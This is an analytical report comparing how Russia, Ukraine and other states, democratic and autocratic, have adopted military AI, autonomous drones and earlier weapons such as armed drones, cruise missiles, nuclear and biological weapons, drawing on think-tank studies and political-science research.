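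Sanctions have not kept American chips out of Russian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a database of parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons, and Bondar found 705 components in it that could support AI on board a drone. American companies made about 69 percent of the memory units, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total. The count covers only parts that Ukraine recovered and chose to list, and it classifies them by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, which may not be where Russia bought them.

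Most of Russia's supply comes through China. In CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*, Wesley Bailey and Daniel Byman report that China's share of Russia's imports of "high-priority" goods, a sanctions list that includes chips and machine tools, rose from 54.3 percent in 2022 to 84.6 percent in 2025. Russia has other routes. In 2024, Indian companies, some of them drug makers, shipped it servers containing about $300 million worth of Nvidia and other advanced chips. But China could now do more damage to Russian drone production than the United States can. After Ukrainian strikes shut Russia's only fibre-optic plant in April 2025, Chinese suppliers filled the gap and raised the price by 150 percent.

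The war has also driven technical specialists and foreign technology companies out of Russia. Bondar gives no figure for the departures, but the state's plans suggest a severe shortage of specialists. Russian universities produced 3,048 AI specialists in 2022, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030. It also expects Russia to need about one million people trained to fly, maintain or build drones by then.

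Money is getting tighter. The federal deficit reached 5.23 trillion roubles (roughly $63 billion), or 2.3 percent of GDP, from January to October, even though Russian oil was selling at its highest price in 12 years (The Moscow Times, *Дефицит российского бюджета вырос до 5,2 триллиона рублей*, 2026). The central bank kept its main interest rate at 14 percent in October (The Moscow Times, *Russian Central Bank Holds Key Interest Rate Steady*, 2026). Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expect that rate to limit the arms industry's access to capital, according to Радіо Свобода, Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service.

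Expensive projects with long development times probably suffer most. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, has advertised swarms controlled from an uncrewed combat aircraft since 2021, but there is no evidence that any Russian unit has used such a swarm. By August 2025 the company had lost a major investor, subcontractors were suing it, and industry observers expected it to go bankrupt.

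### What Russia has fielded

An operator still chooses the Lancet's target. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, and a ground station sends the target's coordinates and pictures to the munition. During the final dive, the operator can switch on software that holds the Lancet on course. One operator called this software "Ira", and Bondar matched the name to IRRA, software that the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, uses in civilian drones for inspecting energy sites and spotting fires. Early versions were unreliable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

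The Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, is much cheaper than the Lancet, and Russia uses more of them. The first model cost about $300, while Bondar puts the Lancet at about $50,000, above other estimates. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets in September 2025. All the mass-produced versions of the Molniya carry simple machine vision. The operator locks onto an object, and if jamming cuts the link, the software follows it to impact. The software tracks contrast and movement and cannot tell a tank from a tractor, so the operator still chooses the target.

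At least one Molniya seems to have gone further and chosen its own target. On 6 July 2026 a drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone for part of its flight. Ukrainian investigators compared the wreckage with that from several other attacks and believe they can prove that AI chooses the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) explains that investigators could read the drone's object-recognition code because its Nvidia Jetson Orin computer was unencrypted.

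The V2U drone, which reportedly chooses its own targets, comes closest to a fully autonomous weapon. Russia has launched it in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems that let an operator reach them. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. They carried a Jetson Orin computer that reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available object-recognition network.

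The evidence that the V2U drone chooses targets comes from its software and behaviour. Its lack of a modem proves only that nobody can recall it, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a modem either. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar infers that they may recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings.

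The modemless V2U also appears to break the standard that Russia described to the UN in the same year, because nobody can switch it off after launch. Its battery limits its range and flight time, and its software may limit the types of target, and Russia counts such limits as human control. No Russian investigation of the Zaporizhzhia deaths has become public, whereas the American military announced an inquiry into its strike on the Minab school.

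Evidence about the long-range Shahed drones is weaker. Ukraine has recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer from one, and Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov claims that the new MS001 version finds targets, picks the most valuable and adjusts its course, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But the computer could be there only to help the drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals, and Klochkov, as a Ukrainian officer, has reason to stress the danger.

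Rubikon, Russia's best-known drone formation, owes much of its success to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt. They need no autonomy because the cable lets a person steer until impact. Rubikon's crews used them to attack Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered the formation's creation in August 2024 as both a combat unit and a training centre, and the ministry staffed it partly from volunteer formations. It is now the leading formation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch that Russia established in 2025. Bondar reports in the command study that the branch's deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, said drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions.

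### Volunteers and the defence ministry

The defence ministry has been trying since the early 2000s to build an automated command system linking sensors, headquarters and weapons. It wrote detailed standards and moved its computers to a Russian operating system, Astra Linux. But the tactical part, which Russia used in a 2016 exercise and put into production by 2018, had unreliable data links and worked badly under jamming. Bondar blames methods and organisation more than technology. The ministry relies on Soviet-era institutes that are good at missiles but poor at software, and it still collects requirements from future users through paper questionnaires.

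Soldiers therefore used whatever worked. They planned routes on AlpineQuest, a hiking app, until a copy containing spyware spread among units in early 2025. They streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and after Russian authorities banned it in 2024, many used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the ban. Civilian developers appear to have created the most successful Russian replacement, Glaz/Groza. The drone pilot marks a target on the screen, Glaz extracts the coordinates, and Groza calculates how an artillery crew should aim. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and the software corrects the aim. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to minutes.

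The ministry has treated this improvised industry inconsistently. It tested Glaz/Groza in early 2024 and had distributed it widely by August 2025. Belousov has praised "garage-level" drone production, and the state paid to mass-produce the Molniya, which volunteers had designed in small workshops. Yet the Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that the Kremlin was centralising control over volunteer groups, preventing them from visiting the front and restricting their crowdfunding. Political control may be one motive, given the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in 2023, but any army would want some order among hundreds of suppliers.

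False reporting would distort the information that command software needs. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* cites a Ukrainian military observer who wrote in March 2026 that Russian commanders had investigated the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade and found it had exaggerated how much ground it held. From June, a pro-war blogger posted videos that the institute considers or suspects to be AI-altered, crediting the brigade with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the front line. A shared digital map based on such reports would show Russian troops in villages that Ukraine still held.

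Russian leaders seem to understand the problem of false reporting, at least for drones. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. It links each strike video to the pilot's personal number, which Bondar writes removes the opportunity to falsify results. The videos also become training data for AI. In China, by contrast, Lim found no article that connected frightened officers' false reports with what military AI learns. The main public evidence for the Russian system is a video of Belousov visiting a command post. Bondar thinks the video is probably propaganda, so the database may work less well than it appears to.

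Faster software also helps less when soldiers must wait for permission to fire from higher up. Staff of a Russian regiment identified the wait for approval as the main delay between finding a target and attacking it. They said that "there is effectively no company-level command" and that battalions decide. Bailey and Byman argue that Russian military institutions reward loyalty over competence and treat initiative as a threat. That resembles the army Talmadge would expect from a fearful ruler, but these habits date from the Soviet era and may have persisted after the fears that produced them were gone.

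### Telegram and Starlink

In February 2026 the front lost reliable access to two communications services, one of them because of the Russian government. The country's media regulator began slowing Telegram, a messaging app with more than 90 million Russian users, saying it had failed to fight fraud and extremism. The Kremlin doubted reports of disruption at the front, according to The Moscow Times (2026), and has repeatedly denied that soldiers use the app. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that they plainly do. Meduza's *How Russia's new Telegram restrictions threaten self-inflicted damage* (2026) noted that soldiers were also using other channels.

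The immediate damage seems to have been mostly financial. The Insider found that troops were using VPNs to get round the restrictions, but that appeals for donations, which pay for a substantial share of what units need, had already suffered. The government wants Russians to move to MAX, a state-backed messenger. A pro-war channel quoted by The Insider predicted that no radar operator would send data over it, for fear of a visit from the state secrecy service. In the first half of April the authorities blocked Telegram almost completely and also acted against VPNs, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska 2026). That must have made the soldiers' workaround harder, though nobody has published a measure of the effect on combat.

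The block is only loosely a political-control limit, because the government was trying to censor the public, not guard against its officers. It is still a constraint that an elected government would have found hard to impose on its own army during a war.

Russian forces also lost access to Starlink when SpaceX shut off the satellite terminals they had been using illicitly. Russia had no equivalent. Its fallback, Gazprom's Yamal network, has four working satellites, compared with Starlink's 10,803, and could not carry drone video. In March, Russia launched 16 satellites for a new network, Rassvet, and one failed within three months. It had planned to have 156 by the end of the year. Bailey and Byman note that the dependence on Starlink had been public knowledge for years.

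Losing those links gives Russia another reason to let drones act alone. One version of the Molniya reportedly used Starlink, and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia five months after the cut-off reportedly needed no link to choose its target. Jamming had been pushing Russian engineers toward autonomy since 2023, so the timing doesn't prove a connection.

### Ukraine as a comparison

Ukraine has an elected government, but like Russia it inherited a Soviet army and faces many of the same battlefield conditions, including heavy jamming. If accountability slowed military AI much, Ukraine should have been well behind Russia. The dates in this table come from the Institute for the Study of War and the three CSIS studies.

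| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that lock onto a target | In use from mid to late 2023 | Demonstrated in March 2024 |
| Drones reported to find and choose targets | V2U, with 30 to 50 launches a day in May 2025 | GOGOL-M "mother drone", first missions in May 2025 |
| Shared battle map and command software | Svod, announced in August 2025 and still not widespread in mid-2026 | Delta, across the force by August 2024 |
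| Artillery software | Glaz/Groza, tested in early 2024 and widespread by August 2025 | Kropyva, the main system in 90 to 95 percent of artillery units |
| Separate drone branch | 2025 | 2024 |
| Who can approve most drone strikes | Battalion | Company, platoon or even squad |

Russia had machine vision a few months before Ukraine, though the real gap may have been smaller because the Ukrainian date is for a demonstration. Neither army was using AI-guided drones on a large scale in June 2025, when the institute made its comparison. Monthly launch figures show that Russia was using large numbers of Molniya drones with simple guidance by that September, but no equally clear figure exists for Ukraine.

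In both Russia and Ukraine, volunteers and small companies at first built what the regular arms industry did not. Ukraine's army then adopted their software as its standard, while the government's Brave1 programme connected drone makers with units. Russia financed and mass-produced a few successful designs, an approach that suited drones better than networks.

The larger gap between Russia and Ukraine is in command systems. Ukrainian volunteers began building battle software in 2014, eight years before the full-scale invasion, and designed it for the soldiers who would use it. On 4 June 2026, Ukrainian drone operators attacked a Shahed launch site at Donetsk airport using commercial satellite images sent straight to their devices. They had coordinates about 15 minutes after the satellite took the pictures. Russia buys satellite imagery from Chinese companies, but Bailey and Byman found no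 sign that its forces process it fast enough for targeting. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their army was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in drone management systems.

Democracy is only one possible reason for Ukraine's lead. The United States has given Ukraine $127 billion in direct aid since 2022, and Western countries trained its troops and tested Delta for compatibility with NATO's systems. Donors attached conditions on auditing and corruption, so some of the accountability that helped Ukraine came from foreign governments. Russia's partners, all authoritarian, set no such conditions.

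Ukraine has also fought under martial law since February 2022, which has postponed elections and widened the government's powers, so it is a poor example of ordinary democratic accountability. It is also fighting for its existence, whereas Russia would remain a sovereign state if defeated. Desperation could explain both why Ukraine reformed its army and why it accepted more autonomy. Science|Business' *Militaries are still waiting for the AI revolution* (2024) reports on a study of defence AI in 25 countries. The study found that almost all of them used AI to assist people, but Ukraine wanted more autonomous machines because of Russian jamming. Heiko Borchert, one of the study's editors, said that "wars readjust your normative preferences". The study also found that Russia and China face many of the same difficulties as democracies in adopting AI.

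Almost everything outsiders know about autonomous Russian drones comes from wreckage that Ukrainian officials examined. On Ukrainian drones, Russia has published much less that independent analysts trust, and Ukraine has little reason to publicise its own mistakes. This imbalance could make Russia look more reckless than Ukraine even if both were taking similar risks.

### How quickly Russia adapts

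One can object that Russia's early failures are a poor guide to its capacity, because it adapted quickly once it chose to. The Molniya first appeared at the front in May 2024, and 16 months later Russia was launching thousands a month. Iran first supplied the Shahed in 2022, and Russia has since moved almost 90 percent of production to its own factories and completed a 6,000-drone contract ahead of schedule. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, credits Russia with a first in autonomous killing, although it is struggling in the wider AI race. Bondar thinks Russia's strength is scaling up what works, largely through training. Crews at a mortar range, an artillery academy and a volunteer drone school all learn Glaz/Groza.

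Bailey and Byman accept that Russia is adapting but say its innovations spread slowly. They say new methods appear in elite units such as Rubikon, then spread through an army that resists sharing lessons. Drone units that looked exceptional in 2023 are now routine, but Bailey and Byman argue that this pace is too slow for the war Russia is fighting.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates tools that fit the existing chain of command from those that would change it. A foam drone, a new fuze or an app that aims a mortar lets a battalion do its existing work faster, and Russia spreads such tools well. Ukraine's Delta system is useful because a platoon can see the same map as a general and act on it. Russia can copy the map, but to get the same benefit it would also have to let platoons make decisions. Svod, Russia's AI command system, will be a good test. United24 Media's *Russia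 Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called "Svod"* reports that it is meant to make up for rigid command and slow decisions.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory and Talmadge's work on coup-proofing would both predict this pattern. The two explanations are hard to separate in the Russian case, because poor organisation and distrust of subordinates produce the same delays. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the fewer-constraints view. Russia's legal freedom may explain why it was willing to fly drones over areas with civilians even though nobody can recall the drones, which matters a great deal for safety. But that freedom has not produced a general lead in adoption.

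### Evidence still missing

Drone wreckage could show how common autonomous targeting has become. Ukrainian technicians already record the parts they recover, and a monthly count of Molniya drones with target-selecting software would show whether Russia is testing the software or using it regularly. Independent specialists would need access to the drones and the code. Examining Ukrainian drones that fell in Russian territory would make the comparison between the two countries fairer, though Russia would have to allow it.

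The best evidence on command software would be the rank of the officer who approves each strike. If company commanders begin to approve their own strikes as Svod spreads, Russia will have overcome the obstacle that Bailey and Byman consider most stubborn. If approvals stay with the battalion despite its spread, a shortage of technology was never the main problem. Intercepted conversations and captured tablets could supply some of this evidence before any archive does.

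The text of the 2022 concept and its implementing orders would show whether the ministry ever required a human to confirm attacks and, if so, whether anyone waived that rule for the V2U. A waiver would mean that Russia had a limit and removed it under the pressure of war.

A lasting ceasefire would allow the best comparison between Russia and Ukraine, because jamming, emergency Western aid and the fear of defeat would all decline, and Ukraine could hold elections again. If Ukraine's parliament and courts then restricted autonomous drones while Russia kept developing them, accountability would explain the difference, and the war would have hidden its effect. If both countries kept the drones but slowed their spending, the war was probably a stronger influence than accountability.

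## Whether autocracies adopted earlier military technologies sooner

China and Russia are only two countries, and outsiders can see little of what either does with military AI. Older weapons have had decades to spread, so researchers can compare most of the world's governments. Political scientists have done this for armed drones, guided bombs, cruise missiles and nuclear weapons, and in most of their results autocracies were no quicker than democracies to adopt them. The main exception is armed drones after 2010, which non-democracies adopted faster, largely because China had begun selling them drones.

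### Armed drones, 1994 to 2019

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, compiled data on which countries pursued or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, and estimated how regime type, security threats such as terrorism, and a desire for status affected the chances of each. Regime type made no statistically significant difference from 1994 to 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. States that wanted status were also more likely to pursue them.

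*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), a Foreign Affairs essay by the same researchers, gives the underlying counts. Three countries had armed drones before 2011, and another 18 obtained them by the end of 2019. According to the full text, which Majalla republished, non-democracies were "more than eight times as likely" as democracies to acquire them in those nine years. DroneXL (2020), a trade site, put the figure at four times in its summary of the essay.

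Even the larger ratio is between two small probabilities. Roughly 170 countries made eighteen acquisitions of armed drones over nine years, or about one per 85 countries in a typical year. With so few acquisitions, reclassifying two or three buyers would change the ratio a lot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

The finding for the earlier period is also weaker than it sounds. Only the United States, Britain and Israel, all democracies, had armed drones before 2011. With only three cases, a real difference between regimes could have gone undetected.

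### Why the seller mattered

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, limits exports of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It also covers drones, because the drones of 1987 resembled missiles more than aircraft. Under the agreement, the United States generally avoids exporting anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. China, which is not a formal member, says the drones it exports fall just below those limits. From 2011 to 2019 it sold armed drones to 11 of the 18 new owners, and nine of the 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired them. The United States sold them only to France.

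China also attached fewer conditions to its drone sales. From 2015, American policy required buyers to obey international humanitarian and human rights law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition to buyers that broke these conditions. Xu Guangyu, a retired PLA general, said China had an advantage because it makes no demands about other governments' "status and internal policies".

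The drone data therefore support the correlation that the fewer-constraints view predicts, but not its explanation. DroneXL lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Pakistan and Uzbekistan among China's customers. Saudi Arabia had no parliament or court that could have blocked such a purchase in either 2005 or 2015. By 2015, however, a major producer had become willing to sell, which Horowitz and colleagues call a supply shock. This removed a capacity limit that American export policy had helped to create.

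Countries without a willing seller had trouble getting armed drones, whatever their form of government. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* describes how a prototype of Russia's armed Stork drone crashed and burned while trying to take off in January 2010. France and Italy could not build the technology either and had to settle for unarmed versions of the American Reaper.

If a lack of domestic checks were the main reason non-democracies caught up, they should also have been keener to pursue drones before China entered the market, and the study found no significant sign of that. Domestic politics could still have influenced who accepted China's offer. A democratic government that bought Chinese armed drones would have had to justify the purchase to its legislature and perhaps to Washington. Germany's parliament kept the military from arming its leased Heron TPs until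 2022, so accountability did hold back at least one democracy while non-democracies were catching up.

### More sellers and many more users

China soon lost its lead in the market. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 633 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, between 1995 and September 2023. Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. Of the 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018, Turkey made 65 percent, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 bought the Bayraktar TB2, an armed Turkish model. The United States reinterpreted the missile agreement in July 2020 to make exports easier, but it has still rarely sold armed drones.

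Drone use has spread faster than ownership of large drones. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) cites conflict data showing that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, while the number of non-state groups that launched a drone attack rose from six to 91. More than two-thirds of the users in the 2023 count were not governments. One engineer with a rebel force in Myanmar can build drones in a cave with a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms. The 2018 and 2023 counts include small commercial drones, so they aren't comparable with the earlier list of 21 countries that owned armed ones, but they show that regime type explains less as a weapon gets cheaper.

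### Democracies, autocracies and regimes in between

Comparing democracies with all other countries groups China with states that hold competitive but flawed elections. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) separated autocracies from these mixed regimes. They found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and that technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones.

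The most democratic and most autocratic countries probably wanted drones for different reasons. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a survey of the research, points out that drones remove the risk to pilots, which makes democracies in particular more willing to strike suspected militants. Authoritarian governments can use them for control at home.

This pattern can distort a simple comparison. Suppose that a fifth of democracies and a fifth of autocracies build a weapon, but only one in 20 mixed regimes does. A researcher who counts the mixed regimes as autocracies will conclude that autocracies adopt weapons more slowly, although full autocracies and democracies adopt them at the same rate.

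Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, found a similar pattern for land-attack cruise missiles. Using data on every such missile that national militaries deployed between 1991 and 2015, they estimated first which countries had the missiles and then what made some arsenals more advanced. Highly democratic and highly authoritarian owners both had more sophisticated missiles than owners in between. Arsenals were also more advanced in states that faced threats, had expertise from related technologies, or belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, although that agreement exists to restrict exports.

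Wealth and security threats mattered most in the spread of guided bombs. Kahn and Horowitz (2023), in *Who Gets Smart?*, studied the period from 1960 to 2017 and found that countries were more likely to acquire these bombs if they faced internal or external threats or had a higher income per person. The effect of threats varied with regime type and with whether a country tended to ratify treaties on the law of war. Kahn and Horowitz theorised that some governments want precision because it helps them obey that law. If they are right, legal constraints can speed adoption as well as slow it, which the popular claim about military AI leaves out.

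The networks that guide precision weapons over long distances spread much more slowly than the weapons themselves. Observers in the mid-1990s expected other states to copy American long-range precision strike quickly, but nearly two decades later it was "still a virtual monopoly" of the US military, according to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. The Soviet Union had imagined a similar system in the 1980s but never fully fielded it.

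None of these studies measures how governments use a weapon after acquiring it. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* argues that autocracies use precision weapons against civilians, as Russia did when it struck Ukraine's power grid, while open media and public opinion push democracies to avoid such harm. That would support the safety part of the claim but not the part about speed.

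The four statistical studies of which countries acquire drones, cruise missiles and guided bombs are not independent of one another. Michael Horowitz co-wrote all of them, and he also developed the theory behind the capacity view. Other researchers might have classified regimes or dated acquisitions differently, though his involvement is no reason to doubt the data.

### Aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and tanks

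In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz chose historical cases that require different amounts of money and reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so most navies did not try to copy them. Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his conclusion that submarines and anti-ship missiles became the "vastly more preferred strategy". A state that doesn't adopt a weapon may be working on a cheaper way to defeat it, as may armies that invest in jamming before they invest in drone swarms.

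The first carrier fleets belonged to Britain, the United States and Japan, whose military came to dominate its politics in the 1930s. Japan used its carriers better than any other country in 1941. The Soviet Union did not get a carrier that could launch conventional jets until about 1990, and China's first entered service in 2012. Autocracies appear among both the earliest and the latest adopters, and the early adopters had long coastlines, large navies and ocean rivals.

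The definition of successful adoption affects the result. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that Horowitz sets the standard for adopting carriers so high that only the United States clearly meets it, which excludes France's nuclear-powered Charles de Gaulle. The standard also matters in studies of military AI, where China could look like a leader if the test is an autonomous drone in service, but a laggard if it is a working joint command system.

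Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. Of the first five countries to test one, three were democracies (the United States in 1945, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960) and two were autocracies (the Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 1964). According to Air University Press, Horowitz explains that many other states that could have built the bomb chose an alliance with the United States instead. A review in the Yale Review of International Studies cites North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, as evidence that a government that wants the bomb badly enough will find the money.

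People who urge democracies to adopt military AI quickly prefer the example of the tank. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for rapid adoption by noting that Britain introduced tanks in the First World War but Germany's systematic adoption of them soon eclipsed it. Germany was a dictatorship by the time its tanks mattered, but it had also lost a major war and changed its regime. Horowitz measures the age of a military organisation from such events, so under his theory the German army was young and therefore easier to change. Democratic France had at least as many tanks in 1940 but organised them worse.

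### The dictators who wanted the bomb

For years, researchers who studied nuclear weapons agreed that regime type had little effect on whether countries sought them. Horowitz found no relationship between a country's Polity score and its likelihood of starting a nuclear programme, and several other statistical studies reached the same conclusion. Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were more likely to seek the bomb, perhaps because it was popular with voters.

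Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that the consensus was wrong because it treated all dictatorships alike. They separated out "personalist" regimes, in which one leader dominates the state and neither the army nor a ruling party can check him. These regimes were substantially more likely than any other kind to pursue nuclear weapons. The result held when they changed the dates assigned to each country's programme and the variables in the model.

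Way and Weeks give two reasons why personalist leaders are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. First, such a leader may want the bomb to protect himself as much as his country, because it could deter foreign powers from removing him. Way and Weeks quote the strategist Lawrence Freedman, who asked readers to imagine how a finished Iraqi bomb would have changed Western calculations in the Gulf crisis. Second, a leader who controls everyone able to object can ignore the expense, sanctions and opposition at home for longer. Their finding is the best statistical support for the idea that a lack of domestic constraints leads governments to pursue dangerous weapons.

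Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, wrote in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. This fits the different-constraints view, in which a ruler can order anything he likes but has weakened the institutions needed to carry out his orders. Stalin is an important exception, since he dominated his state and had a bomb just over four years after Hiroshima. Way and Weeks point out that a personalist regime can still have a highly developed bureaucracy.

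The finding suggests that analysts of military AI should compare kinds of autocracy. Putin's Russia looks personalist. For decades after Mao, China was a party dictatorship in which senior leaders checked one another, but Xi has moved it closer to Way and Weeks's definition of a personalist regime by emptying the Central Military Commission. If the nuclear pattern holds, China should become more ambitious about risky systems and worse at making them work as Xi's control grows.

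### Measures of AI itself

The few comparisons of AI across many countries don't show an autocratic lead, but each measures something other than adoption by military units. *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities* (Kouakou and Szego, 2024) uses patents to compare 33 countries with defence industries from 1990 to 2020. Each patent carries codes for the technologies it involves, and the study counts how often the code for an AI technology appears with other codes. If image recognition appears with missile guidance in two patents and with radar in one, its score is three.

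One index combines scores for 36 AI technologies in each country and year. The scores are rescaled from zero to one, and the technologies whose scores varied most get more weight. The United States came first by a wide margin, followed by Germany and Britain. Countries whose innovation systems performed better, for example by working in many technological fields, scored higher.

The result supports the capacity view for invention. It is weak evidence about adoption by armies, because a patent doesn't show that any unit uses the technology, and governments choose not to patent some military inventions. The index also treats a country's knowledge as permanent, which favours countries that started much earlier.

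Surveillance is the only government use of AI that researchers have counted worldwide. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, searched public sources on 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75. Those countries included 51 percent of advanced democracies, 41 percent of electoral democracies, 41 percent of electoral autocracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that regime type is "a poor predictor" of which countries adopt AI surveillance and that military spending is a better one. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 (80 percent) used it, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28 percent).

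Feldstein's count records only whether a country has any such system, so a few smart cameras in one city count as much as the surveillance in Xinjiang. It also relies on news reports and company announcements, which are easier to find for democracies. Feldstein thought autocratic governments were more likely to abuse the technology once they had it.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, looked at trade instead and reached a conclusion closer to the popular claim. They found 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021. Their table of the average number of import deals per country shows why a raw count can mislead:

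| Source of imports | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies import more surveillance AI in total, but they are also richer and trade more in advanced technology of every kind. So Beraja and colleagues compared each country's imports of surveillance AI with its imports of other frontier technologies, such as robotic and genomic products. Relative to those other imports, weak democracies and autocracies import more surveillance AI, especially from China, and they are more likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest.

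Unver and Ertan (2022) disagree about China's part in this. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, they tested three datasets of AI trade and found that regime type drove American exports, which went to a smaller group of wealthy countries, but not Chinese exports. They also found that more countries bought surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, whereas Feldstein counted 63 countries with Chinese surveillance technology and 32 with American. The results vary too much between datasets to support a confident claim about autocracies and AI.

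If Beraja and colleagues are right, fear of their own citizens makes autocrats especially keen to adopt one kind of AI. We can infer little from this about how quickly the same governments would put AI into weapons or headquarters, where autocrats fear their officers and that fear may slow adoption.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The strongest historical case for the claim, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is missing from all these statistics because the government hid it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once and served as one of its three depositaries, but then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of vaccines and medicines while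 working on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no newspaper, court or legislator in the country could contradict them in public. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

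Because the leaders weren't accountable to the public, they could break a treaty, hide thousands of scientists behind a civilian front and lie about deaths in a large city. A scientist who objected could do little except keep quiet or flee. It's hard to imagine an American or British government concealing work on that scale for so long.

The treaty's design helped as well. It has no routine inspections, and a country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Moscow behaved differently when others could check. Under the 1987 treaty, under which it gave up the SS-23, American inspectors visited Soviet sites and Moscow destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. A radar near Krasnoyarsk is an intermediate case, because its visibility did not prevent a violation but made it hard to sustain. The radar violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American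 satellites spotted it in 1983, and Soviet leaders admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it.

Soviet scientists also justified their work with a mistaken belief. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### Democracies that broke their promises

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the public was angry about chemical and biological testing and because nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. But the CIA secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against his order, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. In 2001, The New York Times reported that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet for defensive research, which some officials thought the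 Biological Weapons Convention forbade.

India comes closer to deliberate deception. In 1992 it and Pakistan promised each other never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons. Five years later, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires declarations and inspections, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. Its press and parliament had not uncovered the weapons before then.

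The closest parallel is Weimar Germany, a democracy that the Treaty of Versailles had barred from having tanks or an air force. Its army trained pilots and tank crews at secret bases in the Soviet Union, out of reach of Allied inspectors. In December 1926, after the Manchester Guardian had revealed some of the cooperation, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament and the government fell, but the training continued until 1933.

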